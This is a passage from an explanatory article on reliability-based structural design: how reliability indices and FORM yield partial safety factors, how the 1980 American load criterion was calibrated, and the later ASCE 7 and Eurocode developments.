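# Reliability-based design and partial safety factors in structural codes

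## How a probability of failure becomes a set of partial factors

Structural codes are the rules engineers use to decide how strong to make a building or a bridge. They require a safety margin because nobody knows exactly how strong a finished beam will be, or how heavily snow, wind and people will load it over the decades. Older codes set this margin with a single factor of safety, which committees chose from experience. Most codes now use partial safety factors, which are separate numbers for separate sources of uncertainty, such as the strength of the steel or the weight of the snow. In reliability-based design, code writers use probability theory to choose these numbers so that structures built to the code all have roughly the same small chance of failing.

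Engineers began replacing the single safety factor with several before they had a theory for doing so. In *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), Galambos recounts that in the 1950s Pugsley proposed multiple factors in England and Soviet engineers wrote them into a specification, while A. M. Freudenthal was publishing the papers that founded the probabilistic theory of structural safety. By the early 1960s engineers had a theory of failure probability and several codes with multiple factors, but they still chose the factors by intuition. The calculation that connects the theory to the factors is fairly short, and it starts with what a single factor fails to control.

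### What a single factor leaves open

In allowable stress design, the traditional method, the engineer calculates the stress that everyday loads cause and keeps it below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion*, a 1980 US National Bureau of Standards report by Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues, gives fractions then in force, such as 0.66 of the yield stress for compact steel sections in bending and 0.2 to 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, flawless specimens for timber. Committees had set them by judgment, according to how variable they thought each material was.

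Suppose that the strength of a beam averages 200 and the largest load on it averages 100, in the same units of bending moment. The factor of safety, taken as the ratio of these averages, is 2. If the standard deviation is 20 for the strength and 25 for the load, the beam has about 1 chance in 1,100 of failing. Raising the standard deviations to 30 and 40 increases that chance to about 1 in 44, although the factor of safety is still 2.

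In *Structural Reliability Methods*, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) instead fix the reliability at a level that corresponds to about 1 failure in 32,000, then find the ratio of average strength to average load needed to achieve it. The ratio is 1.84 if strength and load both scatter by 10% of their averages, and 2.76 if both scatter by 15%.

The probability of failure also depends on the mix of loads. The National Bureau of Standards report compares a heavy beam-and-slab roof with a light folded-plate roof, both made of concrete, carrying the same snow and designed to the same allowable stresses. Engineers can predict the weight of a roof much more accurately than the snow that will fall on it, so the heavy roof, whose load is mostly its own weight, is less likely to fail.

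The problem is worse when one load counteracts another. In a second example from the same report, wind puts one edge of a structure under 500 pounds per square inch (psi) of tension, while the structure's own weight puts it under 400 psi of compression. The net tension is 100 psi and the material can withstand 200 psi, so the factor of safety is again 2. But a 20% higher wind load raises the tension from wind to 600 psi and the net tension to 200 psi, which uses up the whole reserve. According to the report, engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

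That factor of 2 also depends on how the weight is counted. If it is counted as part of the resistance, the structure has 600 psi to set against a wind pull of 500, and the factor falls to 1.2. Ditlevsen and Madsen give a more extreme example, a concrete beam under both compression and bending. By changing the axis about which they take the bending moments, which is an arbitrary choice, they can give the beam any factor of safety from just above 1 to infinity. Only a factor of exactly 1, the point of failure, is unaffected by the choice. A code that prescribes a single factor must therefore also prescribe the formula for the strength.

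### The margin and the reliability index

A limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer meets its requirements. Ultimate limit states include collapse, overturning and buckling. Serviceability limit states include excessive sagging, cracking and vibration, which codes allow to occur more often because they seldom endanger anyone. For a given limit state, let R be the resistance (what the member can carry) and Q the load effect (what the loads impose on it). Failure occurs when R is less than Q, so that the margin R − Q is negative.

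R and Q are both uncertain, so the margin is too. In the first beam R has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and Q has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. Assume that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that neither influences the other. Then the margin is also normal. Its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances:

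mean of R − Q = 200 − 100 = 100

standard deviation of R − Q = √(20² + 25²) = 32.0

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero. Writing μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation,

β = (μR − μQ) / √(σR² + σQ²) = 100 / 32.0 = 3.12

and the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 3.12 that is about 0.0009. The second beam has a margin with the same mean and a standard deviation of 50, so its β is only 2.

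| β | Probability of failure, Φ(−β) | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 15 |
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 160 |
| 3.0 | 0.0013 | 740 |
| 3.5 | 0.00023 | 4,300 |
| 4.0 | 0.000032 | 32,000 |
| 4.5 | 0.0000034 | 290,000 |
| 5.0 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million |

Galambos puts typical values of β between 2 and 6 and suggests, very roughly, that the probability of failure drops tenfold for each unit of β. The drop is 17-fold from 2 to 3 and about 110-fold from 4 to 5. Engineers tend to quote β rather than the probability, partly because β can be calculated from means and standard deviations alone, and partly because they use the probability more to compare designs than to predict how many structures will fail.

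Even when used only for comparison, β shows differences in reliability that a factor of safety hides. Galambos designed a two-span steel beam under each of two sets of rules in the 1978 American steel specification. The allowable stress rules gave a beam with a β of 5.6, while the plastic design rules, which count on the steel yielding before the beam collapses, gave a lighter beam with a β of 3.5.

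### Dividing the margin between strength and load

β measures the safety of the beam as a whole, but a designer needs to know how far to reduce the strength and increase the load. We can find both amounts by considering how the beam would fail if it did.

The beam reaches its limit whenever R equals Q, and that can happen at any value. Both could be 130, with a very weak beam under a slightly heavy load, or 190, with a nearly average beam under an extreme load. We can compare such cases by expressing each value as a number of standard deviations from its mean, then squaring the two numbers and adding them. For independent normal variables, a smaller total means a likelier combination. At 130 the deviations are 3.5 and 1.2, for a total of 13.7. At 190 they are 0.5 and 3.6, for a total of 13.2. The total is smallest, at 9.8, when R and Q are both 161. This is the most likely failure point,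 often called the design point. The square root of this smallest total is 3.12, the same β as before.

Two sensitivity factors lead to that point directly. Each is the variable's own standard deviation divided by that of the margin:

αR = 20 / 32.0 = 0.62 and αQ = 25 / 32.0 = 0.78

Their squares, 0.39 and 0.61, add up to 1 and give each variable's share of the total uncertainty. The coordinates of the failure point are then

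R* = μR − αR β σR = 200 − 39 = 161

Q* = μQ + αQ β σQ = 100 + 61 = 161

The gap of 100 between the two means thus splits into an allowance of 39 for weak material and 61 for heavy load, in proportion to the squares of their standard deviations. A variable with twice the standard deviation of the other has four times the allowance, because the allowance depends on σ both directly and through α. A beam like this one is most likely to fail through a moderate shortfall in strength combined with a somewhat larger excess of load.

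Codes do not start from means, however. They start from characteristic values, which are cautious to begin with. According to Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, the usual choice for a strength is the 5% fractile, the value that only one specimen in twenty falls below. For a changeable load such as snow it is the 98% fractile of the yearly maximum, and for permanent weight simply the median. Taking the 5% fractile for R and, to keep the example symmetrical, the 95% fractile for Q gives

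Rk = 200 − 1.645 × 20 = 167 and Qk = 100 + 1.645 × 25 = 141

Dividing these by the failure point, or the failure point by these, yields the partial factors:

γR = 167 / 161 = 1.04 and γQ = 161 / 141 = 1.14

The designer divides the characteristic strength by 1.04 and multiplies the characteristic load by 1.14 to get their design values, then checks that the design strength is at least as large as the design load. American codes instead multiply the strength by a resistance factor φ, which here would be 161/167, or 0.96.

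A code's partial factors alone don't show how safe it is, because the characteristic values also contain part of the safety margin. In this example they contain most of it. The partial factors are 1.04 and 1.14, but measured from the means they would be 1.24 and 1.61, and their product would be the old factor of 2. If the code used the 98% fractile as the characteristic load, γQ would fall to 1.06 with no change in the beam. Jacinto, Santos and Neves (2020), in *Calibration of partial safety factors using FORM*, point out that the factor for a variable of minor influence can drop below 1, because its characteristic value is already more conservative than the target requires.

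More than one set of partial factors can be correct. Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, works through a 6-metre beam carrying its own weight and a point load at the middle. Factors of 1.05 on strength, 1.34 on weight and 1.44 on the point load give the same cross-section, and so the same β, as factors of 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31. The second set is the one derived from the failure point, and its factors reflect the uncertainties. Any other set that gives the same cross-section makes this beam equally safe, but the choice matters when the same factors are also used for other beams.

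### The first-order reliability method

The running example is unusually simple because its limit state is a subtraction and both variables are normal. Real limit states involve products, ratios and powers, and their variables are often skewed.

In *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, Cornell (1969) proposed a code format based only on means and measures of scatter. It covered physical variability and what he called professional uncertainty, such as workmanship and simplified analysis. He wanted the flexibility of partial factors without their theoretical inconsistencies. In the early mean-value methods, engineers wrote the limit state as a function g that is negative when the structure fails. They linearized g around the means of its variables, then divided the mean of g by its standard deviation to get β.

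The mean-value method can give different values of β for the same beam, depending on how the engineer writes the limit state. A National Bureau of Standards report gives the example of a steel beam that must resist a fixed moment of 1,140 inch-kips, a kip being a thousand pounds of force. The steel's yield stress averages 38 thousand pounds per square inch (ksi), with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 10%. The section modulus, a geometric property that converts stress into bending strength, averages 54 cubic inches, with a coefficient of variation of 5%. The engineer can write the limit state in terms of strength, as yield stress times section modulus minus 1,140, or in terms of stress, as yield stress minus the stress the moment produces (1,140 divided by section modulus). Both expressions equal zero for the same combinations of yield stress and section modulus,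 but the method gives a β of 3.97 for the strength version and 4.28 for the stress version, a fourfold difference in the probability of failure.

Song's course notes, *Topics in Structural Reliability*, give a starker example. Dividing a limit-state function by the square of one of its variables does not change the set of failures, but it raises β from 1.81 to 2.62 and cuts the estimated probability of failure from 3.5% to 0.44%.

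This happens because the method approximates g by a straight line at the means of the variables. Two versions of a limit state agree about where g is zero, but they can differ in value and slope elsewhere, and the means of any adequately safe structure lie well away from the boundary where g is zero. A straight line fitted that far away is also a poor approximation to a curved boundary. *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (Hasofer and Lind, 1974) removed the dependence on how g is written by defining β as a distance. When every variable is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the average structure sits at the origin, and β is the shortest distance from there to the boundary. Rewriting g does not move the boundary, so it cannot change β. The running example already used this definition, since 3.12 was the shortest distance to the line on which R equals Q.

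The first-order reliability method, or FORM, finds this distance for curved boundaries and for variables that are not normally distributed. The procedure in the National Bureau of Standards report is as follows.

1. Write the limit state as a function g of all the uncertain variables. Guess a value of β and start with each variable at its mean.
2. Replace each variable that is not normal with a normal one that has the same probability density and the same cumulative probability at the current point.
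3. Work out how steeply g changes with each variable at that point, and multiply each slope by the variable's standard deviation. Scale the results so that their squares add up to 1. These are the sensitivity factors, positive for strengths and negative for loads.
4. Move each variable to its mean minus αβσ, which lowers strengths and raises loads. Repeat from step 2 until the sensitivity factors settle.
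5. Find the β that makes g zero at the new point, and repeat from step 2 until β settles as well.

For the steel beam, the first guess for the reliability index was 3.0, and successive iterations gave 5.001, 5.136 and 5.144. The failure point was at a yield stress of 24.2 ksi and a section modulus of 47.1 cubic inches. The sensitivity factors were 0.87 for yield stress and 0.50 for section modulus.

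Comparing 5.14 with 3.97 and 4.28 overstates the effect of the new definition, though, because the calculation that gave 5.14 also assumed a lognormal distribution for the yield stress. This distribution is skewed and has no negative values. The mean-value methods took no account of the distribution's shape. With a normal yield stress, the shortest distance is about 4.26. Hasofer and Lind's idea resolves the discrepancy between 3.97 and 4.28, but most of the further rise comes from the lognormal distribution, which makes very weak steel much rarer.

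FORM is an approximation because it replaces the curved boundary with a flat one that touches it at the failure point. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, tested the index on problems with exact solutions and found extremely good agreement. According to the National Bureau of Standards report, the error is small compared with the uncertainty in the input data, except where the boundary is strongly curved, as in some buckling problems.

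### Design values for normal and lognormal variables

Once a code committee has a target β and a sensitivity factor for a variable, it can write down the design value without searching for the failure point. Let V be the coefficient of variation, and count α as positive for strengths and loads alike. For a normal variable with mean μ the design value is

μ (1 − αβV) for a strength, and μ (1 + αβV) for a load.

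For a lognormal variable it is

μ / √(1 + V²) × exp(−αβ √ln(1 + V²)) for a strength, with a plus sign in the exponent for a load.

When V is at most 0.20, Jacinto and colleagues accept the shorter form μ exp(−αβV), again with a plus sign for loads. A partial factor for strength is the characteristic value divided by the design value, and a partial factor for load is the design value divided by the characteristic value.

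The normal formula fails for very variable strengths. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that the average strength needed to reach a given β grows without limit as the coefficient of variation of strength approaches 1/β, which is 25% for a β of 4. This happens because the normal distribution, unlike the lognormal, allows a small chance of negative strength. They consider the normal distribution hardly reasonable for strengths with a coefficient of variation above about 15%. Timber in bending already reaches that limit, since Sørensen gives 15 to 20% as typical.

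Changing the assumed distributions can raise or lower the calculated reliability. If R and Q in the running example are both lognormal, with the same means and standard deviations as before, β falls from 3.12 to 2.70 and the probability of failure rises almost fourfold. As in the steel beam, the lognormal curve makes low strengths rarer, but here the long upper tail of the load outweighs that benefit. The most likely failure point rises from 161 to 180, and the sensitivity factors become 0.38 for strength and 0.93 for load.

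Jacinto and colleagues tabulate the partial factors that follow from a target reliability index of 3.8 and the fixed sensitivity factors of the European codes. A lognormal strength needs a factor of 1.07 when its coefficient of variation is 5%, and 1.51 when it is 30%. For a load with a coefficient of variation of 5%, the factor depends little on the choice of distribution, ranging from 1.05 to 1.10. At 30%, it ranges from 1.20 for a normal distribution to 1.64 for a Fréchet distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution that engineers use for extreme weather. This spread is a concern because records are shortest for the extreme events needed to choose between these distributions.

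### Fixed factors and full probabilistic analysis

Köhler warns that the design-value formulas only appear to let one committee deal with strength and another with loads, because each sensitivity factor contains the standard deviations of both variables. Suppose that the first beam, with normally distributed strength and load, must reach a β of 3.8 and that the coefficient of variation of its strength stays at 10%. The mean strength has to rise from 200 to 229, which also raises its standard deviation. The sensitivity factors for strength and load then change from 0.62 and 0.78 to 0.68 and 0.74, and the partial factors from 1.04 and 1.14 to 1.12 and 1.21. The designer would therefore have to solve the whole reliability problem to find the right factors, and would no longer need them after doing so.

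In a full probabilistic analysis, the engineer assigns a distribution to every uncertain quantity in a particular structure and calculates the probability that the structure will reach a limit state, exactly where possible and otherwise by approximation or simulation. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, reserves such calculations for structures with unusual uncertainties. He reserves a further step, which explicitly weighs the consequences of failure, for exceptional structures. Some codes allow designers to use probabilistic analysis. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that Eurocode 7, the European code for foundations and other work in the ground, lists reliability-based methods as one option alongside partial factors.

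For ordinary buildings, the designer looks up fixed partial factors and never handles a probability. The code committee has already done the probabilistic work for a whole class of structures, choosing factors that bring the class as close as possible to the target reliability. This process is called calibration. No fixed set of factors meets the target exactly for every structure in the class.

Köhler's beam illustrates how much accuracy this compromise loses and how much it improves on the old method. As the span increases, the beam's own weight matters more and the point load, which is much less predictable, matters less. Köhler looked for the three partial factors that would keep β closest to its target of 4.2 over all the spans, and found 1.08 for strength, 1.38 for weight and 1.35 for the point load. The best single factor of safety was 2.20, although the 6-metre beam on its own needed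 2.51. The squared differences from the target add up to 1.88 for the single factor and 0.026 for the three partial factors. The partial factors do better because they can flatten the curve of β against span, while changing the single factor only shifts the curve up or down.

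## The American load criterion of 1980

In the summer of 1979, four engineers calibrated load factors for most American building construction, as Köhler did for one beam. Their factors of 1.2 for a building's own weight and 1.6 for its occupants and contents are still in the American standard. The statistics narrowed the choice of factors, and the engineers made several of the final decisions on practical grounds.

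### From allowable stress to load and resistance factor design

The Soviet rules with several factors date from 1955, while American codes relied on allowable stresses until the 1960s. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Ellingwood recalls that nobody knew what risk of failure a given safety factor implied. He thinks setting factors by judgment works well while technology changes slowly enough for engineers to learn from experience. In the 1970s, staff at the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, investigated disasters including the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof, and found deficiencies in the codes.

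By then the concrete and steel industries were each moving away from allowable stresses on their own. The National Bureau of Standards report quotes the concrete code's rule for bending,

0.9R ≥ 1.4D + 1.7L

where R is the nominal strength, D the dead load (the weight of the structure and everything fixed to it) and L the live load (people, furniture and other movable contents). Plastic design of steel used a factor of 1.7 for both loads.

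Galambos and his colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis began work on a probabilistic code for steel in 1969. In 1978 he and Mayasandra Ravindra published a proposal for load and resistance factor design, or LRFD, in which a resistance factor φ reduces the strength and a separate factor increases each load. The same year Pinkham and Hansell, in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings*, explained the method to practising engineers. Their example is a steel bar in tension:

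0.9 × yield strength ≥ 1.1 × (1.1D + 1.4L)

The outer 1.1 covers errors in the structural analysis. D and L are average loads rather than the usual, more conservative nominal values, so the factors have to provide the whole safety margin. Each load factor came from the formula 1 + 0.55βV, where V is the load's coefficient of variation. For example, a β of 3 and a V of 0.25 give a factor of 1.41. The constant 0.55 replaced the sensitivity factors, so the researchers could calculate a load factor without knowing how much the strength varied.

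The steel researchers based their target β on existing practice. According to Pinkham and Hansell, simple beams designed to the current steel specification had a β of about 2.6 to 3.4, and the researchers recommended 3.0 for members and 4.5 for connections.

Once they had settled the method, their main difficulty was the loads. Galambos recalls that choosing load factors required a broader view than a group working on one material could take. If each material's committee had gone ahead alone, a designer might have had to use one set of loads for a building's concrete floors and another for its steel frame. Leaders of the profession agreed that the loads should be the same for all materials and that they belonged in American National Standard A58, which already set minimum loads for buildings. The Bureau ran the secretariat of the A58 committee, and Ellingwood agreed in 1978 to lead the work.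 Galambos joined him at the Bureau the following summer, along with James MacGregor, a specialist in concrete, and Allin Cornell, who had proposed a probabilistic code format in 1969. The Bureau published their report in June 1980.

### Statistics for loads and strengths

The group first needed a distribution for each load. For loads that change over time, they estimated the largest value in 50 years. The table gives the mean of this maximum, as a multiple of the nominal load in the standard, and its coefficient of variation.

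| Load | Average ÷ nominal | V |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Live | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Wind | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Earthquake | depends on site | above 1.00 |

The group relied on judgment even at this stage. It set the average dead load 5% above the nominal value because many professionals believed that designers tend to underestimate dead load. For live load, surveys and models of office floors gave a V of around 0.14. The group also included two professional estimates, a V of 0.20 for errors in modelling the 50-year maximum and 0.05 for errors in structural analysis. Adding the squares of the three values gives a total V of 0.25, with about two-thirds of the variance coming from the two estimates.

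For wind, the group took speed records from seven cities and allowed for uncertainty in gusts, in the pressure a given wind exerts and in how exposed a building is. They also reduced the load by 15%, since the strongest wind may not come from the worst direction. Snow statistics came from eight cities, most with 25 or 26 years of records. For each load, the group merged the sites into one composite distribution to keep the work manageable.

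They described the strength of most members as the nominal strength multiplied by three uncertain ratios. For a compact steel beam, tests gave strengths averaging 1.02 times the theoretical prediction. The steel was 1.05 times as strong as specified, and the dimensions matched their nominal values on average. Multiplying these gives an average strength of 1.07 times nominal, with a coefficient of variation of 0.13. The masonry standards were so cautious that an inspected brick wall ten times as high as it was thick had an average strength more than five times nominal.

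### The reliability of existing designs

The group then took typical members that only just satisfied the codes in force in 1979 and calculated β for each. The National Bureau of Standards report gives these representative values:

| Member | Loads | β |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | dead + live | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | dead + snow | 2.9 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | dead + live | 2.8 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | dead + snow | 3.1 |
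| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | dead + live | 3.6 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum steel links | dead + live | 2.0 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam | dead + live | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Brick wall, inspected | dead + live | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, uninspected | dead + live | 4.7 |
| Steel beam, Boston | dead + live + earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | dead + live + earthquake | 1.5 |

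Across all the designs, β ranged from 1.5 for some metal tension members to over 7 for some masonry walls. Taken literally, these values mean failure probabilities of 1 in 15 and about 1 in 800 billion, but the authors regarded such probabilities as "notional", useful only for comparison.

Many of the most common members in bending or compression had a β between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally considered them satisfactory. The group therefore chose a target of 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was the main load and 1.75 for earthquakes. The earthquake target corresponds to a notional failure probability of about 1 in 25 over 50 years.

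### Choosing the load factors

The group next calculated the factors that would meet the target exactly for each ratio of live load to dead load. The best dead load factor hardly changed with the ratio. The best live load factor rose as live load made up more of the total, because the more variable load then contributed more of the uncertainty. To find the best fixed factors, the group minimized

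Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ,target − Rᵢ,code)²

In this sum, each i is a design situation, such as a steel beam whose live load is twice its dead load. Rᵢ,target is the nominal strength that would give the target β, Rᵢ,code is the nominal strength that the fixed factors would require, and pᵢ is the weight given to the situation. For steel, the largest weight, 35%, went to live loads of twice the dead load. For concrete, which is heavier, 45% went to live loads of half the dead load. These weights were the authors' best estimates, based on little data, but the results depended more on the range of load ratios than on the weights within it. The formula penalizes excess strength as much as an equal shortfall. The authors could have penalized shortfalls more, but preferred a simple rule for a first attempt.

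They fixed the dead load factor at 1.2. The formula gave a best value of about 1.10, but they doubted that the profession would accept a factor so low when the concrete code had 1.4 and plastic design of steel had 1.7. They then used the formula to calculate the best live load factor, snow factor and φ for each material. Some of the results were as follows.

| Member | Best live factor (φ) | Best snow factor (φ) | φ if the live factor is 1.6 | φ if the snow factor is 1.6 |
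|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | 2.10 (0.96) | 2.32 (1.05) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Concrete beam, higher-strength bars | 1.83 (0.87) | 1.93 (0.93) | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Concrete beam, lower-strength bars | 1.61 (0.82) | 1.56 (0.85) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam | 1.38 (0.59) | 1.08 (0.59) | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The timber values aim at a β of 2.5 and the others at 3.0.

The group replaced the range of live and snow factors with 1.6. They wanted one factor for both loads to keep the rules simple, and a φ of about 0.80 to 0.85 for steel and concrete beams so that committees could later adjust φ for better quality control or a slightly different target. Both 1.6 and 1.7 met these conditions. They chose 1.6 because it gave the committees a little more freedom in selecting φ.

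For steel beams, the lower φ makes up for most of the safety lost by reducing the live load factor from 2.10 to 1.6. When the live load is twice the dead load, the optimal factors require a nominal strength of (1.2 + 2 × 2.10)/0.96, or 5.63 times the dead load, and the simplified factors require (1.2 + 2 × 1.6)/0.78, or 5.64 times. But when the live load is half the dead load, the simplified factors require about 9% more strength than the optimal ones, and when it is five times the dead load, about 3% less.

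The group adjusted the wind and earthquake factors in the same way. For a steel beam under wind, the formula gave a wind factor of 1.71 and a φ of 1.11. But a beam's φ should not depend on the type of load, so the group lowered the wind factor to 1.3, which brought φ back near the values for gravity loads. They lowered the earthquake factor from about 2.3 to 1.5. They considered 1.3 for consistency with wind, but rejected it because earthquake loads are much more variable.

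The group also stayed close to existing practice for wind that acts against a structure's own weight, the situation that engineers blamed for the Ferrybridge failure. It aimed for a β of only 2.0 here and kept the wind factor of 1.3. Reaching 2.5, as in other wind combinations, would have required a factor of 1.5 and made designs more conservative than before.

With S for snow, W for wind and E for earthquake, the recommended combinations were:

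- 1.4D
- 1.2D + 1.6L
- 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W)
- 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L
- 1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S)
- 0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E)

The designer checks each combination and uses the most demanding one. The factors below 0.9 apply to companion loads, which are unlikely to reach their maximum at the same time as the main load.

In the group's examples for steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 with the new load factors and a φ of 0.85. The amount of steel changed little. A typical roof beam needed a section about 4% stronger than before, and a typical floor beam supporting 1,000 square feet needed one about 4% weaker. Galambos found that LRFD gave his two-span beam the same steel section as plastic design.

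### Resistance factors for each material

Calibrating the load factors separately for each material would probably have given different values for steel and masonry. The authors accepted this as a logical result of their method but thought different factors would confuse design offices, since one building may have concrete slabs, a steel frame and aluminium outer walls. With common load factors, the designer can use the same factored loads for every material.

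This works only if the best load factors depend little on the material's strength statistics. In theory there is a dependence, as Köhler warns, but the group found it weak enough to ignore for the members they studied, provided that each material had its own φ.

The committees that write the steel, concrete, timber and masonry specifications set φ, since they know how their materials behave. Once the load factors are fixed, φ controls β. For a member whose strength averages 1.10 times nominal with a V of 0.15, a φ of 0.70 gives a β of 3.3 to 3.8, depending on the ratio of live to dead load. Raising φ to 0.85 reduces β to 2.6 to 2.8. Committees can read these values from charts in the National Bureau of Standards report without doing reliability calculations.

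Committees could also choose different targets for different kinds of failure. The report's illustrations use a β of 4.5 for most welds and bolts in steel structures, and 3.5 for concrete members that fail suddenly. At a β of 3.5, a concrete beam with the minimum steel links would need a φ of 0.60 to 0.64 in shear, while a typical beam in bending would need 0.80 to 0.85 at a β of 3.0.

### The objection to calibrating against past practice

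Calibrating a code to past practice can carry over past mistakes. If the old rules required too little strength against wind or too much in masonry walls, targets based on them will preserve the error and make it look scientific. The group itself calculated lower reliability against wind and earthquakes than against gravity loads, which was reason for concern because no principle of safety required the difference.

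The authors replied that codes evolve and that committees should change them cautiously. They wanted the new rules to give much the same designs overall while removing inconsistencies between members. They also suspected that the calculated reliability under wind and earthquakes was low partly because the calculation considered one member at a time. In a real building, wall panels help carry the wind, and a weak member can pass load to stronger neighbours. The lower reliability did not seem to be causing problems in structures.

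Past performance is better evidence of safety under some loads than under others. Ordinary floors and roofs carry substantial loads year after year, so a serious shortage of strength in common designs would probably have been noticed. Most buildings never experience the earthquake they were designed for, so their survival is weak evidence that a β of 1.75 is enough. The failure investigations of the 1970s had also found faults in the rules for natural hazards.

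Calibration offers some protection against errors in the statistics. If the group overestimated the variability of live load, for example, they also underestimated the β of existing floors and set the target too low by a similar amount. The two errors largely cancel when the new design resembles the old ones, but they may not for a new material or an unusual structure.

The authors left open what to do about the lower reliability under wind and earthquake loads. They asked the profession to show that its calculations for these loads were conservative, show that gravity designs were safer than necessary, explain why the lower reliability was appropriate, or raise the loads. They saw arguments for and against each option and thought the whole profession should debate them.

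### Later editions of the standard

The A58 committee adopted the load factors in the 1982 edition of its standard. The standard became ASCE 7 in 1985, when the American Society of Civil Engineers began publishing it. According to NIST, the steel specification adopted the load criteria in 1986, the timber standard in 1995 and an appendix to the concrete code in 1996.

The load factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load are still in use. The factors for wind, snow and earthquakes have all become 1.0, because ASCE 7 now includes the extra margin in the nominal load. The load combinations in Missouri S&T's *Problem 2.25*, based on an older edition of the standard, already use 1.0 for earthquakes but still use 1.6 for wind.

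The wind factor changed in the 2010 edition. It was 1.6 in the 2005 edition and 1.3 originally, but these two numbers are not directly comparable because later editions apply the reduction for wind direction in the load calculation. SPRI's *Why 0.6*, a roofing industry paper, explains that the 2010 map for typical buildings shows a much rarer wind, with a 1 in 700 chance of occurring in any year. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so a mapped speed about 26% higher has the same effect as a factor of 1.6. According to Professional Roofing's *Mapping the 2010 wind changes*, design pressures should therefore stay about the same outside the hurricane regions of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The new maps are meant to make the probability of exceeding the design wind uniform across the country, whatever kind of storm causes it, according to an editorial in STRUCTURE magazine.

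The current edition, ASCE 7-22, then revised the snow load, where the 1980 calibration had a real weakness. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to averaging over eight sites. The old rules multiplied the 50-year snow load by 1.6 everywhere, but the 50-year load does not show how much heavier a rarer load would be. In Minneapolis, where snow builds up every winter, the extreme years are not much worse than the typical ones. Baltimore gets over three times as much winter precipitation, but its snow usually melts between storms, so a series of heavy storms in unusually cold weather could leave a load far above normal.

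The new maps are based on snow loads calculated for nearly 8,000 measurement sites. Each is the load that would give a typical steel roof beam the target reliability, which for ordinary buildings is again a β of 3.0. In Baltimore the factored ground load rises from 40 pounds per square foot (25 multiplied by 1.6) to 60 (with a factor of 1.0). The total design load on a light roof there rises by 30%, but Maguire and colleagues estimate that this adds only about 1% to the total cost of a metal building. Loads may fall in places with regular heavy snow, such as Minneapolis. At most sites the new factored roof load is between 0.95 and 1.15 times the old one.

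STRUCTURE magazine's *Snow and Rain Loads in ASCE 7-22* adds that roofs had failed in some of the places where the old rule fell short of the target. The factor of 1.6 was a reasonable average, but it could not correct a map that gave regions different levels of safety. The 1980 group had inherited the 50-year snow load from the 1972 standard, so the objection to calibrating against past practice was right in this respect. Showalter and Adams (2025) note in *ASCE 7-22 Flat Roof Snow Load Versus Minimum Snow Load* that the 2024 International Building Code, a model for local codes, also uses the new maps.

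ASCE 7 still provides load combinations for allowable stress design. In a reply to Morrison (2025) in *MA and other State modifications to ASCE 7*, an online discussion among engineers, the structural engineer Ronald Hamburger says the steel specification committee recently found that members designed for wind or earthquakes with these combinations could be overloaded by as much as 30% when checked with the LRFD combinations. The ASCE 7 committee has approved new allowable stress combinations for the 2028 edition that bring the two methods much closer together.

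Bridge engineers adopted the method but not the 1980 load factors, because those factors do not cover traffic. According to NIST, a study for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program followed the same steps of collecting statistics, calibrating to existing practice and calculating factors for a desired reliability. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials published the resulting rules as its standard for highway bridges.

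## The Eurocodes

The Eurocodes are a set of ten European standards for structural design. Unlike the American load criterion of 1980, which served one country, they have to serve more than thirty, each with its own climate and building trades. According to the Joint Research Centre, all the countries of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association have adopted them, as has the United Kingdom. The first standard, EN 1990, contains the safety rules that the others follow. The second gives the loads, and most of the rest deal with one material each, such as concrete (EN 1992) or steel (EN 1993).

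### How EN 1990 organises safety

BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002) is the British edition of EN 1990. For a structure that carries a permanent load and one variable load, its basic rule with the recommended factors is

1.35 Gk + 1.5 Qk ≤ Rd

Gk is the characteristic permanent load, which American codes call dead load. Qk is the characteristic variable load, which may be snow, wind or live load. Rd is the design resistance. To find it, the engineer divides the strength of each material by a partial factor γM and then calculates what the member can carry. In a reinforced concrete beam, γM is 1.5 for the concrete and 1.15 for the steel bars. An American designer calculates the strength of the whole beam first and then multiplies it by φ.

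Each of these factors combines two others. For loads, one covers the chance that the load exceeds its characteristic value and the other covers errors in calculating the load's effects. For resistance, one covers weak material and the other errors in the strength formula.

As in the American code, the partial factors provide only part of the safety margin. The table uses strength statistics and partial factors from *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023). The last column gives the characteristic strength divided by the partial factor.

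| Material | V | Characteristic ÷ average strength | γM | Design ÷ average strength |
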